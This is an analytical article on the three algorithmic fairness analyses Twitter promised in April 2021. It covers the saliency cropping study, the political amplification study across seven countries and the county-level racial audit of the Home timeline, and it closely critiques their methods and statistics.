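# The three fairness analyses Twitter promised in April 2021 and the work left unfinished

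## What Twitter promised in April 2021

In April 2021 Twitter, the social network renamed X in 2023, promised three analyses of whether its algorithms favoured some groups of people over others. The analyses would cover its photo-cropping software, its ranking of tweets across racial groups, and its recommendation of political content in seven countries. Twitter published the cropping and political studies before the end of 2021. A study matching the promised racial analysis appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 16 November 2022, twelve days after the company cut the team responsible.

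The racial and political studies both concern the Home timeline, Twitter's main feed. From 2016 an algorithm chose and ordered its contents by default. Readers could choose to see the newest tweets first instead. In her written evidence to the Senate, *Testimony of Lauren Culbertson* (2021), the company's head of US public policy said that Twitter introduced the option to switch between the two in 2018.

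Platformer's *How Twitter got research right* explained that a social feed usually combines several models, sometimes dozens. Each model estimates how likely a reader is to like, share or comment on a post, and the platform weighs those estimates by factors that keep changing. An auditor therefore has to judge whether such a feed is fair by counting whose posts are shown, because no single rule in the code can settle it. The unit counted is the impression, one showing of a tweet to a user in the Home timeline.

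Twitter's Machine Learning Ethics, Transparency and Accountability team, known as META, made the promise. The team had no connection to the company Meta, as Facebook's parent did not take that name until October 2021. Twitter had already announced a research partnership with the University of California, Berkeley, in 2019, under the professors Moritz Hardt and Ben Recht, to work with a corresponding team at Twitter. Hardt later co-wrote both of the Home timeline studies. In October 2020 Jack Dorsey (2020), then chief executive, told Congress that Twitter's machine-learning teams were drawing up a roadmap on algorithmic transparency and fairness.

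According to Tech Brew's June 2021 interview *A 'building the plane as you fly it' moment*, META's director, Rumman Chowdhury, had led responsible AI at the consultancy Accenture and left in November 2020 to found Parity AI, a startup that worked on how companies audit their models. Twitter hired her team two months later. Jutta Williams, META's product lead, had worked at Google and Facebook.

Chowdhury told Tech Brew that she would be disappointed if her job were only to publish papers, because academics could do that too, and that a team inside the company had a duty to change the product. She described a questionnaire that sorted Twitter's models into high, medium and low risk, followed by tests that META would run with the engineers who owned each model. She also wanted those engineers to have the training and tools to check their own models, so that META would not be the only team looking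 for bias.

### Why the company was under pressure

Twitter's cropping software relied on saliency, a prediction of where in a picture people will look first. In September 2020 users began posting test images to see which faces the software kept in the crop, and it seemed to favor white faces over Black ones. *Everyday algorithm auditing* (2021) uses its title as the name for this kind of amateur investigation. It notes that the person who started this one found the problem by accident while tweeting. Many of those who joined in had some technical background, but few knew much about algorithms of this type. A similar effort in January 2019, about whether the software cropped women differently from men, had attracted much less attention.

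The company replied on 1 October with *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020). Twitter wrote that it had tested the system on pairs of faces before launch and that its analyses so far had not shown racial or gender bias. But it had never published the test, so no outsider could repeat it. Twitter called this "an oversight", said that further analysis was under way and promised to share the findings. The cropping item on the April 2021 list therefore repeated a promise Twitter had made six months earlier.

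Events at Google had given people reason to doubt any company's promise to examine itself. Timnit Gebru, co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, lost her job in December 2020 after a dispute over her paper on the dangers of large language models. Tech Brew (2021) reported that in February 2021 Google also fired the other co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, who had used an automated script to search emails for evidence of discrimination against Gebru. By March people had doubts about Facebook too, after a long investigation, described by VentureBeat, linked the company's AI ethics operations to its failure to deal with misinformation.

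### The announcement of 14 April 2021

On 14 April Twitter launched Responsible ML (for machine learning), a company-wide initiative that META would lead. Williams and Chowdhury wrote the blog post, according to NDTV. Twitter wrote that META would assess "downstream or current unintentional harms" in the company's algorithms and help it decide which problems to tackle first. A wider working group included people from the technical, research, product, and trust and safety teams.

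The post then listed analyses that the public would have access to "in the upcoming months". SiliconANGLE's *Twitter to study its algorithms for unintentional harms* (2021) reproduced the list on the day, and Rappler and MARKETING Magazine carried it in nearly identical words:

- an analysis of the image-cropping algorithm for gender and racial bias
- a "fairness assessment" of what the Home timeline recommended, comparing racial subgroups
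- a study, covering seven countries, of how Twitter recommended content "for different political ideologies"

Twitter also made some looser pledges. It said it was building "explainable" machine learning, meaning tools that would let users understand what informs an algorithm and how it affects what they see. It promised algorithmic choice, which would give people more say in how Twitter worked for them, though it said it was still in the early stages of exploring the idea. It also promised to share what it learned, whether as peer-reviewed papers, data or plain descriptions, and to include "even some of our unsuccessful attempts" to fix problems. Companies seldom volunteer accounts of failed attempts, and these are also the hardest omissions to notice, because an outsider cannot tell whether an attempt went unpublished or was never made.

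The list committed Twitter to less than it might seem. Twitter gave no date beyond "upcoming months", and it did not name the seven countries or the racial groups, or say what measure of fairness META would apply. It was also unclear whether the analyses would consider the race and politics of the people posting or of the people reading. An algorithm can disadvantage the first group by limiting their reach and the second by showing them worse content. Sankaran (2021), in *Twitter will study 'unintentional harms' of its algorithm*, took the political item to be about recommendations for users of different ideologies, but the study Twitter went on to publish measured the reach of politicians and news outlets.

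Twitter said the findings might lead it to remove an algorithm or to write new standards for cases where a policy heavily affected one community. It also warned that the results "may not always translate into visible product changes", and said that in those cases the benefit would be awareness and discussion. The stated purpose of the studies was to "assess the existence of potential harms". Twitter did not promise root-cause analysis, the separate and usually harder job of establishing why a disparity arises, in any of the three listed items.

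### What the Senate heard, and how others received it

Thirteen days later, on 27 April, Culbertson appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, alongside representatives of Facebook and YouTube. Her written evidence presented Responsible ML as one of four efforts to make Twitter more open, with algorithmic choice, the crowdsourced fact-checking pilot Birdwatch, and Bluesky, a project to develop open standards for social media. Culbertson called Responsible ML "industry-leading" and "the very first step".

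Her spoken statement went further than the blog post had. "We plan to implement our findings", she told the senators, according to Rev's *Senate Hearing on Social Media Algorithms Full Transcript April 27* (2021). She did not warn that the findings might lead to no changes. Neither of her statements mentioned the three analyses. Near the end, Chris Coons, the subcommittee's chairman, asked all three companies whether they were considering releasing more detail on how their algorithms weigh different signals, or audits of the algorithms' impact. Culbertson answered the part about audits, citing Responsible ML and saying that Twitter would share "some of our findings" with the public. The April announcement had not offered to disclose the weights inside the ranking system. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official page for the hearing, *Algorithms and Amplification* (2021), has written follow-up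 answers from Facebook and YouTube but none from Twitter.

Outside the Senate, the initiative was received more warmly than might have been expected. The Next Web's *Twitter will reveal how its algorithmic biases cause 'unintended harms'* (2021) noted that people often accuse technology firms of using such initiatives to deflect criticism and regulation, but reported praise from AI ethicists. Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed two months before, commended the approach, and in the site's view Chowdhury's appointment gave the project some credibility. eMarketer's *As ethical AI teams proliferate, will Big Tech listen?* relayed a report of further outside appointments, with Kristian Lum, known for research on machine learning in criminal justice, joining as head of research and Sarah Roberts of UCLA as a consultant.

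These names are fair evidence of intent, because the researchers' reputations could have suffered if the analyses never appeared. But the researchers had no power over the budget. By November 2021, when two studies had been published and well received, Platformer was already cautioning that "teams like this are fragile".

### What a fairness assessment needs

To test whether a ranking system is fair to different groups, an auditor needs a group label for each person, an outcome to compare, and a baseline for what that outcome would be if the system were fair. Twitter's pre-launch test of its cropping software is a simple example. Each trial put two faces from different demographic categories into one image, so the labels came with the pictures. The outcome was which face contained the highest saliency score. Twitter ran 200 trials for each pair of categories and measured how often one beat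 the other. The natural baseline is an even split, which is a version of demographic parity, the standard that an algorithm should select each group at the same rate.

Fairness is harder to judge in a feed, because several baselines are defensible and they can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose tweets by users in group A average 200 impressions each, and tweets by users in group B average 100. If fairness means equal reach, the feed favours A by two to one. But if A's users have twice as many followers, reach per follower is identical. And if a chronological feed would have given A's tweets 150 impressions and B's 100, ranking has raised A's reach by a third and left B's unchanged.

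Statistics alone cannot choose between these. In later comments to the US standards agency NIST, Twitter distinguished statistical bias, a departure from the world as it is, from societal bias, a departure from the world as it ought to be, and complained that technical people overemphasise the former. In the example above, if group B has fewer followers because of older unfairness, dividing by followers builds that unfairness into the baseline, and the feed passes the test by reproducing it. Chowdhury and Williams's team never had an agreed target, either. Platformer pointed out that even if Twitter learned exactly why some content spread further, there was no consensus on what a ranking algorithm should do.

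Labels were a more practical obstacle, and how hard they were to get varied greatly across the three promised analyses. META could test a cropping algorithm on pictures whose subjects someone had already labelled, and an elected politician's party is public knowledge. But Twitter "does not ordinarily collect or associate racial information with its users" (Belli, Yee and colleagues 2022, *County-level Algorithmic Audit of Racial Bias in Twitter's Home Timeline*), so for the Home timeline assessment it had plenty of outcomes but no racial labels to sort them by. The problem was common in the industry. In the summary *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, META researcher Lazovich (2022) attributed much of the difficulty of using popular fairness measures in practice to missing demographic data.

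An auditor who lacks data on race can infer it from surnames or places of residence, predict it with another model, or rely on users who volunteer it. Twitter listed the faults of these methods in the NIST comments. Predicting race with a model raises ethical problems of its own, users who volunteer the information may not resemble the rest, and any of the methods can produce a wrong estimate of the bias under study. Auditors also need to choose categories carefully. US census definitions count Middle Eastern people as white, and a system that appears fair when race and gender are checked separately may still treat Black women worse than everyone else.

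A social network could ask users their race and store the answers, but it would then hold a sensitive record on a very large number of people, which it could misuse or lose. Belli and colleagues called this an "unaddressed tension between data privacy and algorithmic bias". A company can best check for bias if it has the information, but the surest way to prevent misuse is never to collect it. They used the racial make-up of US counties instead of individual users' race.

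## The two analyses published in 2021

Both analyses that Twitter published in 2021 were under way before the company promised them in April. Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra (2021), in *Image Cropping on Twitter*, tested the cropping software on photographs they had collected in November 2020. Huszár, Belli and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter*, studied tweets from April to August 2020. They had conceived the project in November 2019, and their paper went into internal review on 27 August 2020, months before Twitter hired Chowdhury. The two publications are therefore weak evidence of how quickly META could start and finish a new audit.

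### How the software cropped a picture

Twitter began cropping photos by saliency in 2018 to give them a consistent size in the timeline. It had trained the model on three public datasets that record where people look in pictures. When a user uploaded a photo, the model gave each point on a grid a saliency score. The software then trimmed either the width or the height, keeping the highest-scoring point in the frame. It repeated this for each preview shape that devices needed. If the left and right halves of the photo had nearly the same scores, the software cropped to the centre instead.

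Taking only the top point had a side effect that Yee and colleagues called argmax bias, after the mathematical term for picking the option with the highest value. Even if two faces in a group photo had almost identical scores, the software would choose the higher one every time. Everyone who uploaded the same picture got the same crop, so a widely shared photo would repeatedly show one person and leave the other out.

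### The test for race and gender

The test photographs came from Wikidata, a public database whose entries often record a person's gender and ethnic group. Yee and colleagues gathered 4,073 pictures of celebrities and kept the 2,788 that showed Black women, Black men, white women or white men, the four groups with enough photos to compare. For each of the six pairings, they drew one random photo from each group, joined the two side by side, and recorded which one contained the highest-scoring point. They did this 10,000 times per pairing.

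Their standard was demographic parity. In their notation, the software disadvantages group *a* relative to group *b* if

$$\frac{P(R=1 \mid A=a)}{P(R=1 \mid A=b)} \le 1-\epsilon$$

where *A* is a person's group, *R* = 1 means that the top point fell on that person, and ε is however much slack the auditor allows. Perfect parity gives a ratio of 1. The widest gap they singled out was between white women and Black men: the model chose the white woman 63.5% of the time, which makes the ratio 36.5 ÷ 63.5, or about 0.57.

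Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021), the blog post that accompanied the paper, reported the other gaps as differences from an even split. Women had an 8% advantage over men, meaning the algorithm favored them in about 58 of 100 comparisons. White people had a 4% advantage over Black people, and the racial gap was wider among women (7%) than among men (2%).

The paper's margin of error, about one percentage point, covers only the chance involved in drawing pairs from this set of photos. The set had just 213 photos of white women, so each one appeared about 47 times in every comparison that included that group. Drawing more pairs could not show whether a different set of photos would give the same result.

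Even within this set, the racial gap depended partly on what else was in the frame. When Yee and colleagues scored each photo on its own and then compared the scores, the preference for women remained, but the preference for white men over Black men reversed and the preference for white women over Black women shrank. They suggested contrast as a reason for the racial gap, since most of the photos had dark backgrounds, against which lighter skin stands out. They called this explanation speculative, and they did not study whether the model's preferences came from the eye-tracking data used to train it.

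Outside researchers then ran a similar test on different pictures. Prabhu, Whaley and Birhane, in *Auditing saliency cropping algorithms*, used the Chicago Faces Dataset, a set of standardised portraits with similar lighting and expressions, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender. They stacked two faces in a tall, thin image with a white block between them, copying the format of a viral test picture of Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell, and ran 500 images for each pairing. Most of the racial gaps were much larger than Twitter's:

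| Comparison | Yee and colleagues | Prabhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| White women chosen over Black women | 57% | 82% |
| White men chosen over Black men | 52% | 59% |
| White women chosen over Black men | 63.5% | 90% |

Black women and white men came out almost even, at 256 to 244. The larger figures aren't necessarily the true ones. In 2020, Prabhu had informally tested 92 pairs from the same set of faces on plain white backgrounds, and the results had leaned towards Black faces. The later audit warned that changing one detail, such as the lighting or the shape of the image, could radically alter the outcome, and that this made it "worryingly easy to ethics-wash the survival ratios in any direction". I read the two studies as showing that the software often treated groups unequally, but by an amount that depended too heavily on the pictures for a single number to measure its racial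 bias.

### The "male gaze" complaint

Users had also complained that the software cropped photos of women to their bodies. Critics called this an algorithmic "male gaze", a term from film theory for showing women as sexual objects for male viewers. Yee and colleagues checked 100 photos of men and 100 of women, choosing tall pictures with more than one high-scoring region. For each gender, at most 3 of the 100 crops missed the head, and those usually landed on something like the number on a sports jersey. Twitter reported finding no evidence of objectification bias.

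Prabhu and colleagues examined 336 full-length photos of women at red-carpet events and got a very different figure. They judged that 138 of the crops, or 41%, resembled the male gaze. The rate ranged from 19% to 79% across seven albums. The cause was much the same as in Twitter's own test. The highest-scoring point was often on a sponsor's logo behind the woman or on something she was wearing, which moved the crop down her body.

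The auditors had picked photos like the ones that had drawn complaints, so 41% is not the rate for pictures of women in general. But it is a realistic rate for someone posting from an awards ceremony, and Twitter's small sample had missed it. When the auditors applied Twitter's cropping rules to Apple's saliency scores, every crop centred on the face, which suggests that the fault lay in Twitter's model and not in its cropping rules.

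Yee and colleagues argued that a picture cropped to a woman's body can demean her whatever the software was responding to, since viewers know nothing about jersey numbers and saliency scores.

### Why Twitter dropped automatic cropping

This was part of the paper's wider argument that no fairness score could settle the matter. Even a model with perfect parity would determine how people appeared in their own posts without understanding the picture. Cropping one person out of a photo of two software engineers means something different from doing it to a photo of two criminals. The paper compared several fixes. Choosing the focal point at random, in proportion to the scores, would reduce argmax bias but make crops unpredictable. Letting users choose the point would give them control but require extra work. Yee and colleagues recommended removing saliency-based cropping, and Twitter agreed that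 how to crop a picture was "a decision best made by people".

By then the change had reached most phones. Twitter had begun testing uncropped previews in March, and Engadget's *Twitter is rolling out full-size image previews on mobile today* (2021) reported their release to everyone on iOS and Android on 5 May, two weeks before the study came out. The website did not stop cropping previews until 10 November, according to Engadget's *Twitter has stopped cropping image previews on the web, too* (2021), and tweets embedded in other sites still had cropped pictures. Removing the software also meant that Twitter did not have to find out why the software favoured some faces, an option it would not have with the Home timeline.

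In between, Twitter (2021) invited outsiders to look for harms in the model that its own team had missed, in what it called the industry's first algorithmic bias bounty. Entries were open from 30 July to 6 August, and Tech Brew (2021) reported that Twitter paid $7,000 in prizes. Platformer recounted that the winning entry showed the model favoured slim, young and light-skinned faces, and that another found a bias against people with white or grey hair. 9to5Mac listed entries showing that it favoured Latin over Arabic script and emoji with lighter skin. These findings added to Twitter's own study, which had tested only race and gender. But the company described the contest as a one-off, and it was already retiring the model.

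### A control group without ranking

The political study used a randomized control group, which outside auditors of social media rarely have. When Twitter began ranking the Home timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old chronological feed to monitor and improve its algorithm, and added a share of new accounts as people signed up. The researchers later compared this group with a random 4% of accounts that had the ranked timeline. In the version of *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* that the journal PNAS published in December 2021, Huszár, Ktena and colleagues put the groups at 11.6 million and 46.5 million accounts in June 2020, many of them inactive.

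Because chance decided who went into which group, the two should have had similar interests and followed similar accounts at the outset. The researchers counted how many people in each group saw at least one tweet from a given party on a given day. A tweet counted as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. The amplification ratio is then, leaving out small constants that prevent division by zero,

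$$a = \left(\frac{R}{4C} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

where *R* is the number of people reached in the ranked group and *C* the number reached in the control group. The 4 allows for the ranked group being four times as large.

Suppose 1,000 people in the British control group see a tweet by a Conservative MP one day. Equal reach would mean 4,000 people in the ranked group. If 11,040 see one, the ratio is 11,040 ÷ 4,000 − 1 = 1.76, or 176%, which is the study's figure for the Conservatives. The ratio compares a party's reach only with its own reach under chronological order, so it doesn't show which party reached more people.

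### What the political study found

Huszár and colleagues identified 3,634 accounts of national legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany. They chose these countries because each had enough Twitter users in the control group and reliable lists of politicians' accounts. In each country, they compared the largest mainstream party on the left with the largest on the right.

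Ranking increased the reach of all the major parties, and in six of the seven countries it helped the right significantly more. In the seventh, Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. The gap was largest in Canada, where ranking increased the Liberals' reach by 43% and the Conservatives' by 167%. In the UK, it increased Labour's reach by 112% and the Conservatives' by 176%.

The pattern in Canada and the UK remained when the researchers excluded senior ministers and their opposition counterparts. Ranking also did not simply favour the party in power, since the Conservatives governed in the UK but were in opposition in Canada. It generally amplified far-left and far-right parties less than moderate ones, contrary to a common belief about such algorithms.

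The effects for American news outlets were much smaller than those for politicians, and they depended on who rated the outlets. The researchers examined about 100 million tweets linking to articles and sorted the outlets by political leaning. Several teams inside Twitter had objected to relying on one organisation's ratings, so the study used two, AllSides and Ad Fontes Media. Under the AllSides ratings, partisan outlets gained more than centrist ones, and the partisan right gained marginally more than the partisan left, which gained 12%. Under the Ad Fontes ratings, the partisan left gained the least, at 10.5%, and the other categories differed little.

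### Why parties differed when their politicians did not

Amplification varied widely among individual politicians. Some had amplification ratios as high as 400%, while others reached fewer people on ranked timelines than on chronological ones. But in the United States, the UK and Canada, the researchers found no statistically significant link between a politician's ratio and their party.

Both results can be true because a party's total counts each reader once, however many of its politicians that reader sees. For example, there might be two parties with two politicians each, and two groups of readers of equal size. If every politician reaches 100 people chronologically and 200 with ranking, each has a ratio of 100%.

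- In the first party, the politicians have separate chronological audiences, so together they reach 200 people. With ranking, their audiences overlap by 100, and together they reach 300. The party's ratio is 50%.
- In the second party, the same 100 people see both politicians chronologically. With ranking, the party again reaches 300 people in all. Its ratio is 200%.

The second party looks far more favoured, though ranking treated all four politicians alike. Huszár and colleagues showed that overlap could produce such a mismatch, but they did not report how much of the real gap it explained. The gap may also arise because a few very widely seen accounts can dominate a party's total, whereas the individual test gives every politician equal weight. The individual test may also have missed a real link, especially since politicians within a party vary so much.

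Ranking widened the combined audience of mainstream right-wing parties more than that of their rivals, but a typical right-wing politician had no detectable advantage. The finding therefore does not support the broader claim that Twitter's algorithm favours right-wing politicians.

### Limits of the experiment

Ranking could still affect what the control group saw. If someone with a ranked timeline saw a tweet and retweeted it, followers in the control group could see it too. Because of this interference, as researchers call it, the experiment cannot give an unbiased estimate of ranking's effect. Huszár and colleagues expected interference to make the two groups look more alike, so they thought their figures were probably too low. That is plausible for amplification overall, but less certain for the gap between parties, because one party's supporters may retweet more than another's.

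People in the control group also got personalised results elsewhere on Twitter, such as suggested accounts to follow, which could affect what appeared in their chronological feeds. The ranked timeline both reordered tweets and added some from accounts the reader did not follow, and the ratio cannot separate these two effects. Some people in the ranked group had temporarily switched to the latest tweets, but the study still counted them as ranked.

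All the authors had worked for Twitter as employees or paid consultants, and the company could have blocked publication. They reported that internal reviewers asked for no changes to the paper. Twitter offered other researchers aggregated data on request and said it had not yet established why the disparity arose.

Twitter had also used the experiment to adjust its ranking over the years, so the figures describe the algorithm of mid-2020 and may not hold for later versions. The direction of the effect seems to have lasted. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared real users' feeds in February 2023, after Elon Musk had bought the company, and found that right-leaning accounts still gained more visibility from ranking than left-leaning or neutral ones. In an experiment on X that Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) published in *Nature*, the algorithmic feed showed more conservative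 posts and pushed traditional news outlets down, according to Nature Asia (2026).

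## The audit of the Home timeline for racial bias

Of the three promised analyses, only the racial audit used data that Twitter gathered after making the promise. Belli and colleagues studied people who tweeted between 1 and 9 September 2021 and compared their reach across US counties. After adjusting for follower count and number of tweets, they found slightly less reach in counties where White people made up more of the population and slightly more where Black people did, although they call the second link not significant in the paper's text. The audit did not measure how ranking changed anyone's reach, so it cannot show that the algorithm caused either difference.

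### From data to publication

Belli and colleagues showed a poster with the same coefficients as the full paper at EAAMO, a conference on equity and access in algorithms that ran from 6 to 9 October 2022 in Arlington, Virginia. Twitter cut META about four weeks later. Belli and colleagues posted the full paper on arXiv on 16 November and revised it on 10 February 2023. The revised file is only one kilobyte larger, so they probably changed little.

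They had probably finished a draft by the spring. EAAMO (2022) set a submission deadline of 20 April and offered poster places to some submissions that it did not accept as full papers. *Report on the 2nd ACM Conference on Equity and Access in Algorithms* (Falcettoni, Machuve and colleagues, 2023) lists 55 posters and 39 talks from more than 150 submissions. Reviewers also judged the posters, but the organisers reserved the right not to check every technical detail and left posters out of the proceedings. Acceptance was therefore a modest endorsement of the audit's figures.

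The paper does not mention the April 2021 promise, so the match between them is inferred from subject and authorship. Twitter had promised to compare Home timeline recommendations across racial subgroups, and the audit tested whether authors from some racial groups received more impressions than others. The lead author, Luca Belli, was META's co-founder and research lead, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's profile *Luca Belli*. Two co-authors, Kyra Yee and Uthaipon Tantipongpipat, had written the cropping study. Belli and colleagues described their work as the first large-scale audit of racial bias on Twitter, so the company had probably not already published a different study to keep its promise.

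### How the audit measured reach

Twitter had no record of its users' race, so the audit compared counties instead of individual users. Belli and colleagues assigned each user to the county where they logged in most often between 10 and 24 August 2021. Some locations came from IP addresses, which are imprecise, and a person who mostly used Twitter at work or in a library could be assigned to the wrong county. The study covered tens of millions of users. A 2018 Census Bureau survey supplied the share of each county's residents who identified as Black or White.

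The next step was to adjust each author's impressions for followers and output:

$$\text{normalized impressions} = \frac{\text{unique impressions}}{(1+\text{tweets}) \times (1+\text{followers})}$$

An author with 400 unique impressions, 9 tweets and 99 followers scores 400 ÷ ((9 + 1) × (99 + 1)) = 0.4. If the median US user scored 0.3, the audit would class this author as an amplified user. By definition, half of all users are amplified, so only their share in each county could vary.

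"Amplified" has a different meaning in the racial audit than in the political study, which compared ranked timelines with chronological ones. The racial audit counted impressions only in ranked timelines, so an author who scored 0.4 there and 0.6 in chronological timelines would still count as amplified, even though ranking had reduced their reach. The poster's labels, "promoted" and "demoted", were even more misleading because they implied that the algorithm had done something to each user.

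The formula assumes that impressions rise in proportion to both tweets and followers, which Belli and colleagues called a simplification. This assumption can distort the scores. Suppose an author has 99 followers who see every tweet. One tweet brings 99 impressions and a score of about 0.5. If the audit counted each reader once per tweet, nine tweets bring 891 impressions and a score of about 0.9. If it counted each reader only once over the whole period, the score would be about 0.1. The paper's definition of a unique impression allows both methods. Either way, people could move across the median just by tweeting more often, and usage patterns differ between counties, as acknowledged in the poster.

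### What the regressions found

Belli and colleagues fitted a straight line through the counties,

$$Y = \alpha + \beta X$$

where *X* is the share of a county's residents in a racial group and *Y* is the share of its Twitter users who are amplified. A positive β means that counties where the group is larger tend to have more amplified users. For each group, they ran one regression that gave more weight to counties with more Twitter users and another that treated all counties equally.

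| Group and weighting | β, with 95% confidence interval | Change in amplified share per 10 points | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, weighted by users | 0.0524 [0.0322, 0.0726] | +0.52 points | 0.8% |
| Black, counties equal | 0.0593 [0.0358, 0.0827] | +0.59 points | 0.8% |
| White, weighted by users | −0.1451 [−0.1609, −0.1294] | −1.45 points | 9.5% |
| White, counties equal | −0.0660 [−0.0862, −0.0458] | −0.66 points | 1.3% |

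According to the weighted regressions, if half the users in one county are amplified, a county whose Black share is 10 percentage points higher would have about 50.5% amplified users, and one whose White share is 10 points higher would have about 48.5%. Judging by R², the share of the variation between counties that the regression line accounts for, a county's Black share explains almost none of the variation in amplification, and its White share explains about a tenth.

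The difference between the two weighted results must also partly reflect residents of other races. If every American were either Black or White, the coefficients would be equal and opposite, but the White coefficient is nearly three times as large as the Black one. An appendix repeats the analysis without Hispanic or Latino people in either group and reports similar coefficients, 0.0561 and −0.1222. It has no separate results for Hispanic, Asian or Native American residents, although Twitter's promise referred to "racial subgroups" without limiting them to two.

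### Is the Black result significant?

The paper's description of its results does not match its table. Belli and colleagues wrote that the size of a county's Black population "is not significantly associated" with normalized impressions, and that the White population has a "small, but statistically significant" negative link. By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant at the 5% level if its 95% interval excludes zero. The interval for the Black population excludes zero, running from 0.0322 to 0.0726. The intervals for the other three regressions on Black population share, including the two in the appendix, also exclude zero.

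When all counties are weighted equally, the text treats only the White coefficient as significant, perhaps meaning that the Black association was too small to matter. But the two coefficients are almost the same size, −0.0660 for White and 0.0593 for Black.

A better defence would be that the intervals are too narrow. The standard method treats counties as independent, but neighbouring counties often have similar populations and Twitter habits. The weighted Black interval would have to be about 2.6 times as wide to include zero. That is possible, but the paper reports no such correction. A drafting error seems more likely to me, partly because the results section also cites the appendix table for its main regression figures.

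I would therefore trust the table and call the association with Black population positive, statistically significant by the paper's own intervals, and very small. Either way, the regressions give no evidence that authors in counties with larger Black populations had less normalized reach.

### The averages that are not averages

A second analysis at first appears to show the opposite. Belli and colleagues split the counties at the median Black share, and separately at the median White share, then compared the distribution of amplified users in the two halves. They said they would report the mean of each distribution, and the table lists "means" of 30.38 for counties with larger Black populations and 31.60 for those with smaller ones. If these figures are percentages of amplified users, they would suggest that counties with more Black residents did slightly worse.

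They are almost certainly something else. The census list had 3,219 counties, which makes halves of 1,609 and 1,610. The audit could not place any users in 120 counties, and 90 of those were in the half with larger Black populations. That leaves 1,519 counties, and 1,519 ÷ 50 is exactly 30.38. The same calculation reproduces all four figures:

| Half of the counties | Counties with data | Divided by 50 | "Mean" in the paper |
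|---|---|---|---|
| Larger Black share | 1,519 | 30.38 | 30.38 |
| Smaller Black share | 1,580 | 31.60 | 31.60 |
| Larger White share | 1,591 | 31.82 | 31.82 |
| Smaller White share | 1,508 | 30.16 | 30.16 |

This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic and does not appear in the paper, but the standard errors in the same table also fit a division by 50. The 50 probably comes from a histogram with 50 bars, each showing how many counties fall within a narrow range of amplified-user shares. The "mean" would then be the average number of counties per bar, which depends only on how many counties have data and not on how widely their users were seen.

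Total variation distance, the other measure in this analysis, is more informative, though it does not show the direction of a difference. It runs from 0, when two distributions are identical, to 1, when they do not overlap. It was 0.17 for the split by Black population and 0.19 for the split by White population. If the same 50 bars were used, a random division of the counties would produce an average distance of no more than about 0.10, so chance alone is unlikely to explain either figure.

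But the distance does not show which half had more amplified users, or even whether the averages differed. Some of the distance could come from differences in county size. In a county with 20 Twitter users, the amplified share can easily be 30% or 70% by chance, while in a large city it will usually be closer to the national figure. If one half contains more small counties, its distribution will be more spread out even if ranking treats everyone alike.

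### From counties to people

A pattern among counties can run in the opposite direction from the pattern among the people who live there. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 Twitter users:

- In the first, 400 users are Black and 40% of them are amplified, compared with 60% of the 600 White users. The county total is 520, or 52%.
- In the second, 100 users are Black and 40% of them are amplified, compared with 50% of the 900 White users. The county total is 490, or 49%.

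The county with more Black users has more amplified users overall, yet Black users do worse than White users in both counties. Belli and colleagues warned about this problem, noting that all the amplified users in a county with a large Black population could in principle belong to other groups. The audit also used census figures for the racial mix of residents in place of the racial mix of Twitter users, without adjusting for the difference.

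Differences between urban and rural areas could explain some of the White result. Belli and colleagues suggested that urban areas may have more events that people tweet about. They named urban or rural status as a plausible confounder, one that affects both a county's racial make-up and its reach, but did not control for it. If tweets from cities get more reach for any reason, and cities have smaller White shares than rural areas, the White coefficient would be negative even if race played no part. The regressions are at least consistent with this, since the White coefficient more than doubles when counties with more Twitter users are given more weight.

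The 120 missing counties are less of a concern for the weighted results, which depend mostly on places with many users. Some had only a few hundred residents, so it would not be surprising if nobody there tweeted that week. Others had too many residents for that explanation, and Belli and colleagues suspected that their data processing had lost users. About 5.6% of counties were missing from the half with larger Black populations, compared with 1.9% from the other half.

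### What the audit could say about the algorithm

The audit had no chronological timelines for comparison, so it could not have shown the effect of ranking even with a perfect record of each user's race. Twitter had a group of accounts that did not receive ranked timelines, and Belli and Hardt had already used it for the political study. The racial audit excluded impressions from those accounts, and the paper does not explain why it did not use them as a baseline. A control group of about 1% may have been too small, since it would supply only a handful of impressions for a typical author, but combining all the authors in a county would have reduced that problem.

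Without such a baseline, Belli and colleagues assumed that an unbiased timeline would produce the same share of amplified users in every county. They recognised that this was debatable. Groups use Twitter differently, and some people use it to talk to friends and don't want a larger audience. A lower share in one county might reflect that preference, a difference in what people post, or unfair ranking.

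Dividing by followers could also hide older disadvantages. The audit covered only about a week, so it could not show how such disadvantages build up. In its comments to NIST, Twitter warned that feedback loops can turn a negligible disparity into a harmful one and recommended continuous monitoring of models in use.

Belli and colleagues released their county data so that others could extend the work. The dataset covers 3,099 counties and has 121 columns, of which only two come from Twitter: the share of amplified users in each county and the county's share of US users. The rest is census data. No reanalysis appears to have been published. Researchers could calculate the missing averages, add urban and rural classifications, test other racial groups, and check whether the association found for Black residents survives a correction for similarities between neighbouring counties. But the file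 has no chronological baseline and no information about individual users, so it cannot answer the two largest questions.

### Privacy and the missing labels

Recording users' race would be the most direct remedy, but Belli and colleagues considered the conflict with privacy unresolved and did not recommend it. The county method avoided that conflict but was less precise. It also depended on racial segregation in the United States, because location is a poor indicator of race where people of different groups live side by side. Belli and colleagues cautioned that the method might not work in countries with a different history.

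Twitter's comments to NIST described the same obstacle in lending. Except for mortgages, US law generally bars lenders from collecting information on race, so they often have to infer it from names and addresses to check for discrimination.

It may be possible to test for bias without giving a platform a permanent record of everyone's race. EAAMO's *Accepted Papers and Posters* lists two other projects on this problem from the same poster session, one on measuring fairness without knowing sensitive attributes and another on measuring demographic disparities privately. Outside researchers have also assembled some of the information that Twitter lacked. *DomainDemo* (Yang, Goel and colleagues, 2025) links the websites shared by a panel of more than 1.5 million Twitter users to the users' race, age, location and other characteristics. The data covers what they posted from 2011 to 2022, but not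 how many impressions those posts received.

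## What was unfinished when the team was cut

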